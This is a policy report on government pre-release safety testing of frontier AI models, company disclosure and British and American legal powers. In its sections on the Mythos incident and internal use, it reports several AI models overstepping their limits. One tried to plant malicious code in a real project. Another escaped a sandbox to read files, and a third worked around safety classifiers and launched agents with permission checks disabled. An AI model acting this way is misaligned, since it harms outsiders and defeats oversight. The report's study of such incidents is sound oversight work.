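| What do they get? | From Anthropic: versions from several stages of development, non-public configurations and data on safeguards | Often a version with reduced safeguards or none |
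| Who sees the results? | The developer and parts of the British government | The developer and federal experts who take part |
| Who may publish them? | No rule announced | No rule announced |
| Can a bad result delay a release? | Only if the developer chooses | Only if the developer chooses |

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) summarises Anthropic's unusually full description, from September 2025, of its cooperation with government researchers. The researchers had access to systems still in development, internal security information, early safeguards and data from the company's classifiers. Testers who can see a classifier's data can look directly for gaps instead of guessing what it will block, as an attacker must. Anthropic changed its defences in response to the researchers' findings.

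The announcements leave out important practical terms, including how many days testers get, whether a company may read a report before publication, whether it may withdraw a model halfway through a test, and what counts as a breach. When Anthropic released a model in September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI first, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had broken an agreement.

Neither institute can hold back a release. In October 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). He was appealing to their judgement because he had no power to order them to wait.

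### How much the public learns

The most informative publications are the institutes' own reports on named models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly published the results of their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By contrast, UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report names no models, and CAISI's detailed public assessments from 2026 are mostly of Chinese models.

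Even a report on a pre-release test is usually published after the model is released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and UK AISI published its finding about simulated supply-chain attacks on 28 September, 25 days later. Customers who bought the model in its first three weeks did so without a warning that the developer could use before launch.

The fullest public account of a single model's behaviour followed the institute's own accident. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to plant malicious code in a real project during the July tests, and on 23 October 2026 AISI (2026) published an investigation of why. Its researchers rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran the model in it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also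 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

That finding affects how reassured anyone should be by a model's belief that it is in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count an attack on simulated people as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A tester could treat such an attack as harmless role-play if the model's belief were well founded.

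On the same day, Anthropic, the developer, published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Its description of the test conditions matches the institute's. Readers can compare two separate accounts of the same runs, which is rare. But the institute had little choice about disclosing an event that had affected outsiders. It faces no such pressure when an ordinary test finds a worrying weakness, and nobody outside knows how many of those results have stayed private.

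### Government testing in three system cards

For most models, the public learns about government testing from the developer's system card, if at all. Three Anthropic cards from 2026 treat the subject quite differently.

The summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists cyber range testing by UK AISI alongside five other capability evaluations. It concludes that the model was better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5, particularly at exploiting the vulnerabilities it found. The summary doesn't separate the institute's contribution to this conclusion from the company's.

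Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. According to its summary, findings from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, support Anthropic's assessment of automated AI research, and an unnamed partner saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. The general section on external testing states that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and that outside evaluators contributed to its decisions. Neither that section nor the summary names a government tester. UK AISI had tested the previous Mythos model, but a reader who didn't already know that would have no reason to notice that these sections don't mention it.

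The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, has a separate section on UK AISI's testing, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). The review places that section in the alignment chapter, whereas the Opus 5 summary mentions the institute under cyber capabilities.

A card can therefore show that a government took part, but the company chooses how much to include and where to put it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how far outsiders can rely on such documents. It assesses how open and verifiable the reporting is, not how safe the models are. Even if a card were perfectly clear, somebody with access to the model would still need to check it.

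### The dispute of August to October 2026

The US government had begun to control who could use new American models before the dispute with Britain started. In June it temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by restricting exports. By mid-July it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). UK AISI was still able to test Mythos 5.

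On 4 August the institute published its report on the July incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged that both security controls and the model's behaviour had failed. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring.

Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Citing a Financial Times report, Jones (2026) writes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 for testing, the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to widen access to partners in the US and abroad.

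Jones describes Mythos 5.1 as a model designed specifically for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which makes the omission sound narrower than it was. According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 has the same weights (numerical parameters) as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released for general use, and the two differ only in their safeguards. British testers could presumably buy access to Fable 5.1, but its safeguards would block many of the dangerous tasks they needed to try.

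The institute that had found a fault in Mythos 5 couldn't test Mythos 5.1 before release, so it couldn't check the repair for itself. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. These figures suggest a large improvement, but they come from the company, which cautioned that the test doesn't predict behaviour in the real world.

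The decision worried British officials. Some people feared a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). In public, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

Anthropic's reasons were not clear at first. The company's pause on external cyber evaluations may have contributed. American restrictions on the model might also explain the decision, but Ticong points out that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite similar restrictions. The institute had suspended its riskiest cyber tests, but it had not stopped all testing and examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that same week.

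On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

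A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners. This is partly reasonable. If a new model can find unknown flaws in software that the US government uses, the government would want to fix them before anyone else sees the model. But giving a model to an allied government's testers is very different from releasing it to the public, and Opus 5.5 and the two OpenAI models had already launched when Politico reported the request. Making the British testers wait for models like these would mean that many customers got access before they did.

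The official also described the review as "our policy with every new frontier model". But UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, so either American testers had finished with that model first or the administration had not applied the policy consistently.

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, but the company declined to comment. Henry de Zoete, one of UK AISI's directors, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so its response to the request is much less certain than Anthropic's.

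On 9 October the administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request to keep models from Britain. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters' requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

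On 12 October Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was conducting "rigorous evaluations" of the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. In its announcement, the Cabinet Office didn't name the models or say whether any of them was still unreleased. It credited the US government with a part in the outcome, so British access seems to have resumed with American agreement.

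Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. Narayan's statement came 41 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. The longer figure is a better measure of the delay for that model, but it may still be too short, because Narayan did not say that Mythos 5.1 was among the models under test.

### Later models

Cooperation seems to have recovered with Anthropic's next Mythos model, Mythos 5.2. If its system card came out with the model on 9 November, as system cards usually do, UK AISI must have done the work described in the card before the launch.

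It is less clear whether the institute had access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. For the Zero Energy test, the institute evidently received a version that ordinary customers can't get, but it has not said that the test took place before release. The institute therefore has access to capable models again, but the public still can't tell how early it gets each one.

### How well have companies kept their promises?

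The best figures come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which examined an earlier set of promises. In 2023, 16 companies had made eight commitments to the Biden administration, including testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and marked each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

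| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest overall score (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Average overall score | 53% |
| Average score for protecting model weights | 17% |
| Companies scoring zero for protecting model weights | 11 of 16 |

These scores measure visible compliance. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about its security gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, so the 17% probably understates how well companies protect their models. Still, the public had very little evidence that most of the companies were keeping this promise.

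The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because it only requires seeing whether a company has published one. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, the month after the deadline, or about 60% of the 20 companies that had signed the commitments by then. The count does not distinguish thorough frameworks from vague ones.

People may disagree about whether a company has kept its commitments, even for a single model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card (Google's term for a system card) about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. The commitments set no deadline for publishing a system card and appoint nobody to settle such disputes.

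### The case for voluntary access, and how it held up

The best argument for voluntary access is that it started quickly. UK AISI was testing unreleased models within about a year of the Bletchley summit. Three years after the summit, Britain still has no statute on frontier AI. If the government had waited for a law before asking for access, it would have missed several generations of models, and the institute's staff would have had much less to learn from.

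Voluntary cooperation can also produce material that officials wouldn't have known to ask for, such as the early safeguards and classifier data that Anthropic supplied. A legal demand has to describe what the company must hand over, but an engineer who wants help with a problem can show it to the testers. Companies may also be more open with an institute that can't fine them for what it finds.

Events in 2026 support this argument. UK AISI published an embarrassing result about GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra without cyber safeguards. The institute's relationship with Anthropic also continued after an incident in which Anthropic's model deceived a stranger, and each side published its own analysis of what went wrong. Fear of losing access doesn't seem to have softened either of the institute's reports.

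Companies have been less willing to share information that exposed them to blame outside a technical partnership. OpenAI, for example, delayed telling Australia about the Medicare breach, even though the Australian government was the victim and needed the information promptly to protect itself. Friendly exchanges between researchers are poor evidence of how a company will behave when it has wronged a government.

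The September dispute exposed a different weakness. The interruption came from a third party, the US government, so more trust between engineers, which had not broken down, would not have prevented it. The US government had shown in June that it could cut off a developer's foreign customers. In September the White House only asked the companies to hold back their models, but a request from a government with that power is much harder to refuse than one from UK AISI. Anthropic apparently complied in the same month that Amodei was publicly urging governments to "pace the frontier", which shows that a chief executive who wants more government involvement may still be unable to guarantee a particular government access.

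The same events suggest that CAISI's voluntary access is fairly secure. An American developer has strong reasons to cooperate with its home government, whether or not a contract obliges it to. British and Australian access to American models depends on separate decisions by the company and the US government. A British law could change the company's decision, but access would still depend on the US government's.

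### Models that stay inside the company

Voluntary testing agreements focus on a model's release, but developers use their models internally before then and may decide never to release some of them. The public descriptions of the agreements include no duty to bring in government testers when internal use begins.

Developers can make substantial use of a model before releasing it. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch announcement for its November models, Anthropic reports that the models helped its engineers during prerelease testing to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. It also reports that the models designed three working electronic devices and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

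Internal use also speeds up the development of the next model. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR that AI was accelerating research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic sets that threshold and decides when a model has crossed it, so an outside critic has no way to overturn the decision.

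Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, discusses its coverage of unreleased models and the company's review before internal deployment. Anthropic argues in the report that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misaligned behaviour is more likely to come from internal use than from external use. If that is right, a test tied to release comes after the more dangerous period for those risks has begun. This does not apply to misuse by criminals, most of whom get access only when the company releases the model or somebody steals it.

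Some information about internal behaviour does reach the public later. The Mythos 5.1 card reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks and, in very rare cases, launching other agents with their permission checks disabled. Together these events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. But a company's own use can involve a great many responses, and at that rate a million of them could include up to 100 such events. Anthropic judged that the model had been trying to finish users' tasks and was not pursuing a goal of its own.

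Readers learned about those events because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and wrote a card for it. If Anthropic had kept the model for its own staff, it might not have written one. Government testers would have seen the model only if Anthropic had decided to show it to them.

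## Can anyone in the UK compel an AI developer to disclose?

As of early December 2026, no British authority has a general power to make a developer hand over a frontier model for safety testing or disclose the results of its own safety tests. Several regulators can demand information from AI companies, but only to enforce the laws they are responsible for, such as data protection law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contains a clause on AI agents that could lead to wider powers. At the end of November the bill was still before Parliament, and the clause will impose no duties until ministers make regulations under it.

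### What ministers have said about UK AISI

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the technology secretary planned to give UK AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". She mentioned no new powers for the institute.

A member of the House of Lords tried again in October, asking whether the government would add binding regulatory functions to the institute's advisory role. In *AI Security Institute*, Lloyd (2025) described the institute's commitment to scientific research and repeated the preference for existing regulators.

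Regulating at the point of use means that an AI system's use determines which regulator is responsible for it. If a hospital uses a model to read scans, the medical devices regulator is responsible, and if a bank uses the same model to decide on loans, the financial regulator is. This makes sense for most software, because the dangers of a loan decision have little in common with those of a missed tumour. It works badly for a frontier model that its developer has not yet released, since nobody outside the company is using it and no sector regulator has an obvious reason to ask about it. Both ministers said "most" AI systems, which left room to treat the few most capable ones differently.

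MPs were more impatient by 20 May 2026, when one asked Narayan, the AI minister, in the Commons whether relying on voluntary commitments was still enough. According to the exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, he pointed to the rules that apply at the point of use and said there were "some voluntary requirements on top of that". The phrase sounds contradictory, but it describes UK AISI's position fairly, because developers are expected to cooperate but face no legal consequences if they don't.

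The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds then said that the institute's tests before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan answered that existing law had made a number of those images illegal. His answer reasonably defends the law on images, but it doesn't address her question about testing before release, because the law he described applies after somebody has made an illegal image.

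UK AISI is also legally part of the government. It has been part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, though the government may have rearranged its departments since. The Cabinet Office issued the AI announcement of 12 October 2026 jointly with the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and a Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Moving the institute to another department would not give it new powers over companies.

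### The promised law on frontier models

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election had promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the voluntary testing agreements binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers.

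No such bill appeared. In the exchange of 20 May 2026, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Narayan replied that ministers had delivered 75% of their AI opportunities action plan and that technology was reviving productivity. He didn't say whether there would be a bill.

The drawback of having no law became clearer that autumn, when the White House asked developers to keep new models from British testers. In a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said that the government had worked with the laboratories and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The discussions ran from a gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models under evaluation.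 Without a law, ministers could only use persuasion. Kyle's law might not have overcome American objections, but it would have given developers a British legal duty to weigh against the White House's request.

In the same statement, Narayan told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own technology. He proposed no statutory powers for UK AISI, and in December 2026 ministers refused to create a new AI regulator.

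### What existing regulators can demand

Ministers often list the laws that already apply to AI. Lloyd mentioned data protection, competition and equality law in her October 2025 answer, and added online safety in a February 2026 answer recorded in Hansard. Three of these fields have a regulator with strong powers to obtain information from technology companies.

The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner can send a company an information notice, which requires it to answer questions, or an assessment notice, which requires it to let officials inspect how it handles personal data. A developer might have to explain which personal data it used to train a model, its legal basis for doing so, and how it responds when people ask it to delete their data. An organisation must also assess the risks before using personal data in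 a way likely to endanger people's rights, and the Commissioner can demand that assessment.

This is transparency about a real risk, but the Commissioner has to be investigating something to do with personal data. A test of whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a company's network may involve no personal data, and then the Commissioner has no reason to ask for it.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. As well as documents, Ofcom can require a company to carry out a test or to let Ofcom staff watch remotely, in real time, as the company demonstrates how an algorithm works. If a company fails to comply with an information notice, a senior manager it has named as responsible can be prosecuted.

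A social network that lets users share AI-generated images falls under the Act, and so does a chatbot that searches the web. A chatbot that only holds private conversations with one user at a time can fall outside it. Narayan told MPs in May that the government had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under requirements on illegal content. Ministers have to use those powers before any additional chatbot is covered. Even then, Ofcom would ask how a chatbot came to produce illegal material and what the company had done to stop it. Those questions have little to do with whether the underlying model might evade human control.

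The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can demand information when it investigates a merger, a cartel or a company that may be abusing its position. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave it further powers over the largest technology firms, including the power to make a company perform a specified demonstration or test. In October 2025 the CMA used the Act to designate Google as having strategic market status in general search, which lets it impose special rules on the company. The designation covered the AI-written summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant. The CMA might therefore order Google to show how its summaries treat a rival's website, but it couldn't use these powers just to find out whether Gemini helps people write malicious software.

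| Regulator | What it may demand from an AI company | Highest penalty for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner | Information, documents and inspections concerning personal data | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Ofcom | Information, tests and demonstrations concerning a regulated online service | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
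| CMA | Information, tests and demonstrations concerning competition or consumer protection | Generally 1% of worldwide turnover, plus daily fines |

The penalties are large enough to matter to a frontier developer, and the powers to require tests show that Parliament is willing to let a regulator examine a company's systems. But the regulators' legal purposes don't cover the risks UK AISI studies, and regulators can't use their powers outside those purposes. If Ofcom used an online safety notice to investigate biological weapons, the company could ask a court to strike down the notice.

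Even if a regulator's demand succeeded, the public and UK AISI might not learn what the developer disclosed. The laws that let these regulators collect confidential information also restrict what they may do with it, and an official who discloses it without a lawful reason can commit an offence. The law allows each regulator to share information for certain purposes, but UK AISI can't count on receiving a developer's answers just because it is part of the same government.

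### Parliament, the courts and the public

Committees of the House of Commons can formally send for people and documents. In November 2018 a committee investigating Facebook used this power against the founder of another American software company, who was visiting London and had internal Facebook papers he had obtained through a lawsuit in California. The founder handed over the papers after Parliament's Serjeant at Arms went to his hotel, and the committee published many of them. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, refused the same committee's requests to give evidence and suffered no legal penalty. The power can work on someone who is in the UK and has the documents with them, but it is a poor basis for regular oversight of companies based in California.

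Judges can also order a developer to disclose documents, but only if somebody brings a case and the documents are relevant to it. For example, a photographer suing over copyright might learn a lot about a model's training data but nothing about its ability to attack networks.

Members of the public can use the Freedom of Information Act to request information from a government department, including material from UK AISI, but not from a private developer. The Act has exemptions for information that a company supplied in confidence, for commercial interests and for national security, and these would probably cover most of the institute's unpublished test results.

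### How AI came into the cyber bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 to update the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, not to regulate frontier models. The regulations require operators of essential services, such as energy, health, transport and drinking water, to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. According to Westminster Brief's record of a debate on the bill, a minister said that the government regulated "only where we must" and that the scope of the NIS Regulations was therefore "precise".

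The bill adds data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It also lets regulators designate the most important firms serving these organisations as "critical suppliers", which gives those firms security duties of their own. The bill doesn't list AI developers as a category.

Members of both Houses tried to change that. At the Commons report stage in June, *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed allowing regulations to give the government "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. This was a power to stop a system rather than examine it. In the Lords, the crossbench peer Lord Birt proposed an amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), to bring software and platform providers into scope.

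The Lords committee met on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's official list of the bill's stages and papers, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Ministers refused at that point to bring AI vendors into scope. However, Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on 4 September that ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. Such a power might keep a dangerous model out of Britain, but it would be of limited use without a way to find out which models were dangerous.

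Days later, on 8 September, Sobel was due to present a much more radical proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban the development of superintelligent AI in the UK as a first step towards international rules. The government said that a ban wasn't the "right approach" but that it was exploring targeted measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill probably won't become law, because backbenchers' bills rarely do without government support.

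The idea bears on disclosure because a government can't enforce a ban on a level of ability it can't measure. The campaign group ControlAI has drafted its own bill, the *UK ASI Security Bill*, which would make ministers specify "precursor skills" that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence, including the ability to break into computer systems without help and to acquire money. Somebody would have to test AI systems for those skills, and companies would have to allow the testing.

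Narayan's statement of 12 October marked a change in the government's position. Ministers were now considering how the cyber bill's regime could deal with AI cyber risks and "loss of control", which the Cabinet Office describes as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Narayan gave three examples: identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and investigating AI incidents so that others could learn from them. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said that day.

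A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its own amendment. Less than seven weeks earlier, ministers had told the Lords committee that they would not extend the bill to AI vendors. In the meantime, OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal and the dispute over British access to models had become public.

### What the AI agent clause would do

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that ministers will follow it with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. Secondary legislation means detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. Parliament can usually approve or reject these rules but can't rewrite them.

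Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the same clause in more alarming terms. She writes that officials could inspect AI companies largely as they saw fit, test their systems and order developers to run tests of their own, and that ministers could punish any company that refused. UK AISI has no powers of this kind now. Inspections would let officials examine how a company runs its systems, testing would give them access to the systems themselves, and ordering a developer to run tests could produce evidence that doesn't yet exist.

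The clause leaves important definitions to later regulations. These could define an "AI agent" as only a finished product, such as one that books appointments for a hospital, in which case the hospital's software supplier may have to answer the questions. If the definition also covers the general-purpose model inside the product, the model's developer may have to answer them too. The regulations will also have to define an incident. In UK AISI's own accident of July 2026, an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and the maintainer refused it. That would ordinarily count as a near miss, but the maintainer of a small software project isn't an operator of an essential service, so a rule limited to essential services might not require anyone to report it.

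There is a decent argument for deferring these details, because AI agents are changing quickly and a definition that Parliament wrote into an Act in 2026 might exclude the most dangerous systems of 2028. But this flexibility also makes the clause hard to judge, since a government could ask Parliament for a clause like this whether it wanted a light reporting scheme for hospitals or the power to inspect Google DeepMind.

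Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill will raise the maximum fine from £17 million to £17 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is greater. The 4% limit applies to companies with a turnover above £425 million. If ministers apply that maximum to the new AI duties, a company with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £800 million. AI developers can't be fined for breaking those duties until regulations create them.

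### Does it reach AI developers anywhere in the world?

Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as critical suppliers, wherever the developer is based. She applies this to open-weight models as well.

She is right that a foreign address would not be a defence. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that the organisations the bill adds to the NIS regime come into scope if they provide relevant services in the UK, whether or not they are established there. Many British laws work this way. Without such a rule, a data centre company could escape its duties by registering in Delaware.

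But supplying an essential service in Britain is a much narrower condition than developing AI anywhere. The bill as introduced lets a regulator designate a firm as a critical supplier only if the firm supplies goods or services directly to a regulated organisation and relies on network and information systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must also be able to cause disruption with a significant impact on the economy or daily life. A hospital that uses a chatbot to draft letters could probably manage without it for a week. The case for designation would be far stronger if an electricity network let a supplier's AI agent control its equipment.

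The word "directly" is also a difficulty, because many organisations get their AI models through a cloud provider or a software company, which may then be the direct supplier. Open-weight developers are even further removed. If a British energy firm downloads a Chinese model for free, the developer may have no contract with the firm and may not know the firm exists. Critical-supplier status looks like a poor way to reach such a developer, though regulations under the new clause could perhaps do so by another route.

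On the other reading, the clause mainly binds operators of essential services, and ministers' explanations support this. Narayan said in his statement that the aim was to protect essential services better. He promised to consult on the proposals with "the operators who would need to deliver them", such as hospitals and utilities. The rest of the bill also works through these organisations, which its regulators already know.

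This reading is the better guide to what the government is likely to do first. The obvious early regulation would require operators to keep records of what their AI agents do and to report when one goes wrong. That falls well short of the worldwide inspection regime Smith describes, but her warning still has some basis. An investigator who wants to know why an agent shut down a pumping station will soon need information that only the developer has, and the power she describes to make developers test their models would be pointless if it applied only to water companies. The clause seems to cover operators first while leaving ministers room to trace a problem back to the developer.

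Suppose an AI agent working inside a hospital's network starts deleting patient records. The hospital would have to tell its cyber regulator and, because the records are personal data, probably the Information Commissioner too. The Commissioner could question the developer about the data. But nobody would clearly have the power to demand the developer's earlier tests of whether the model ignored instructions, unless those tests were relevant to how the data was protected. Regulations under the AI agent clause could fill this gap.

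Enforcement abroad would still take time. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet. The company argued that British data protection law didn't apply to it. The Upper Tribunal decided that the law could apply, but not until October 2025. A frontier developer with an office and large customers in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, would find it harder to ignore a British order. The regulator would have much less leverage over a developer with no British staff, assets or customers.

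### Where the clause stands

The Lords agreed the clause on Monday 26 October. Smith complained that ministers had introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving that day as the only real chance to examine it. The complaint is fair about the Lords, whose committee had finished its work on the bill before the clause existed. The Lords gave the bill its third reading on 2 November. MPs had a chance to examine the clause on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). On 28 November the magazine still described the bill as progressing through Parliament.

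A bill becomes law once both Houses agree on the text and the King gives Royal Assent. Ministers would then still have to consult industry, write the regulations and put them to Parliament. The five questions about a power therefore have only partial answers.

| Question | The AI agent clause, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who may demand? | Nobody yet; regulations would give powers to ministers or regulators, and the government has not promised UK AISI a role |
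| What? | Potentially inspections, tests of AI systems and information about incidents |
| From whom? | Most clearly from operators of essential services; possibly from developers whose systems they use, including foreign ones |
| At what moment? | Undecided; the government has emphasised incidents and near misses, most of which would come after an operator has started using a system |
| With what penalty? | None yet; the bill's general maximum is £17 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is greater |

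The timing matters most for UK AISI, which wants to examine models before release. A duty to explain an incident would help investigators, but it wouldn't by itself give the institute early access to the next model. Ministers could try to require testing before an operator deploys an AI agent in, say, a power station. That testing would still happen after the developer had finished the model and used it internally, and very likely after it had sold the model to other customers.

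Regulators could also share information they collect under the bill with authorities abroad. The government's October changes would restrict this sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A British regulator could therefore share its findings with American and Australian authorities without making them public in the UK.

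## Can anyone in the US compel an AI developer to disclose?

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to submit a frontier model for safety testing before release. However, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since 1 January 2026, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. CAISI enforces neither law. The federal government has other powers over developers, and in June 2026 it used one to cut off a company's foreign customers.

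### Why CAISI has no power to compel

CAISI is part of NIST, which doesn't regulate AI developers and so can't fine them, inspect their offices or order them to produce documents. Congress created what is now NIST in 1901 to maintain the country's measurement standards, and the agency writes standards and guidance that private companies can adopt or ignore. CAISI has no statute of its own, and a commerce secretary can't give it a power over companies that Congress hasn't granted. NIST said when it announced CAISI's newest agreements with developers that the agreements would drive "voluntary product improvements".

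NIST's documents can still become binding when somebody with legal authority adopts them. For example, federal law requires federal agencies to use encryption that meets NIST's standards. Congress could likewise require developers to test models by a method CAISI had written, and leave enforcement to another body.

### The 2023 order and its reporting rule

The federal government has tried only once to make frontier developers as a group report on their work. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Presidents mostly use the Act to give government orders priority, but it also lets the government collect information about what industry can produce. The order required developers to tell the Commerce Department what very large models they planned to train, how they protected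 the model weights, and how the models had performed in safety tests.

The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An advanced chip of the time could perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would have taken about 116 days to reach the threshold. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

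In January 2024 the White House said that the department had used the Act to make developers report, so some information did reach the government. That September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to tell the bureau every quarter about any covered training they were doing or planned to start within six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. The answers would have been confidential. Wilfully disobeying the Act carries a fine of up to $10,000, which is small for companies of this size, though it can also mean a year in prison.

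Critics said that Biden had stretched a law about defence production to cover commercial software. They had a point, because the government wasn't using the order to buy anything for the armed forces, but the courts never settled the question. The bureau had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service). A later president could try again if the Act is still in force, but most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

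### From an "FDA for AI" to a voluntary order

In early May 2026, several outlets reported that the White House was considering checks on new models before release. Axios said the possible measures included "pre-clearance". Some officials compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. Such a body could refuse to approve a release.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June does not compel developers to disclose anything. The text in the Federal Register sets out three forms of cooperation, all voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

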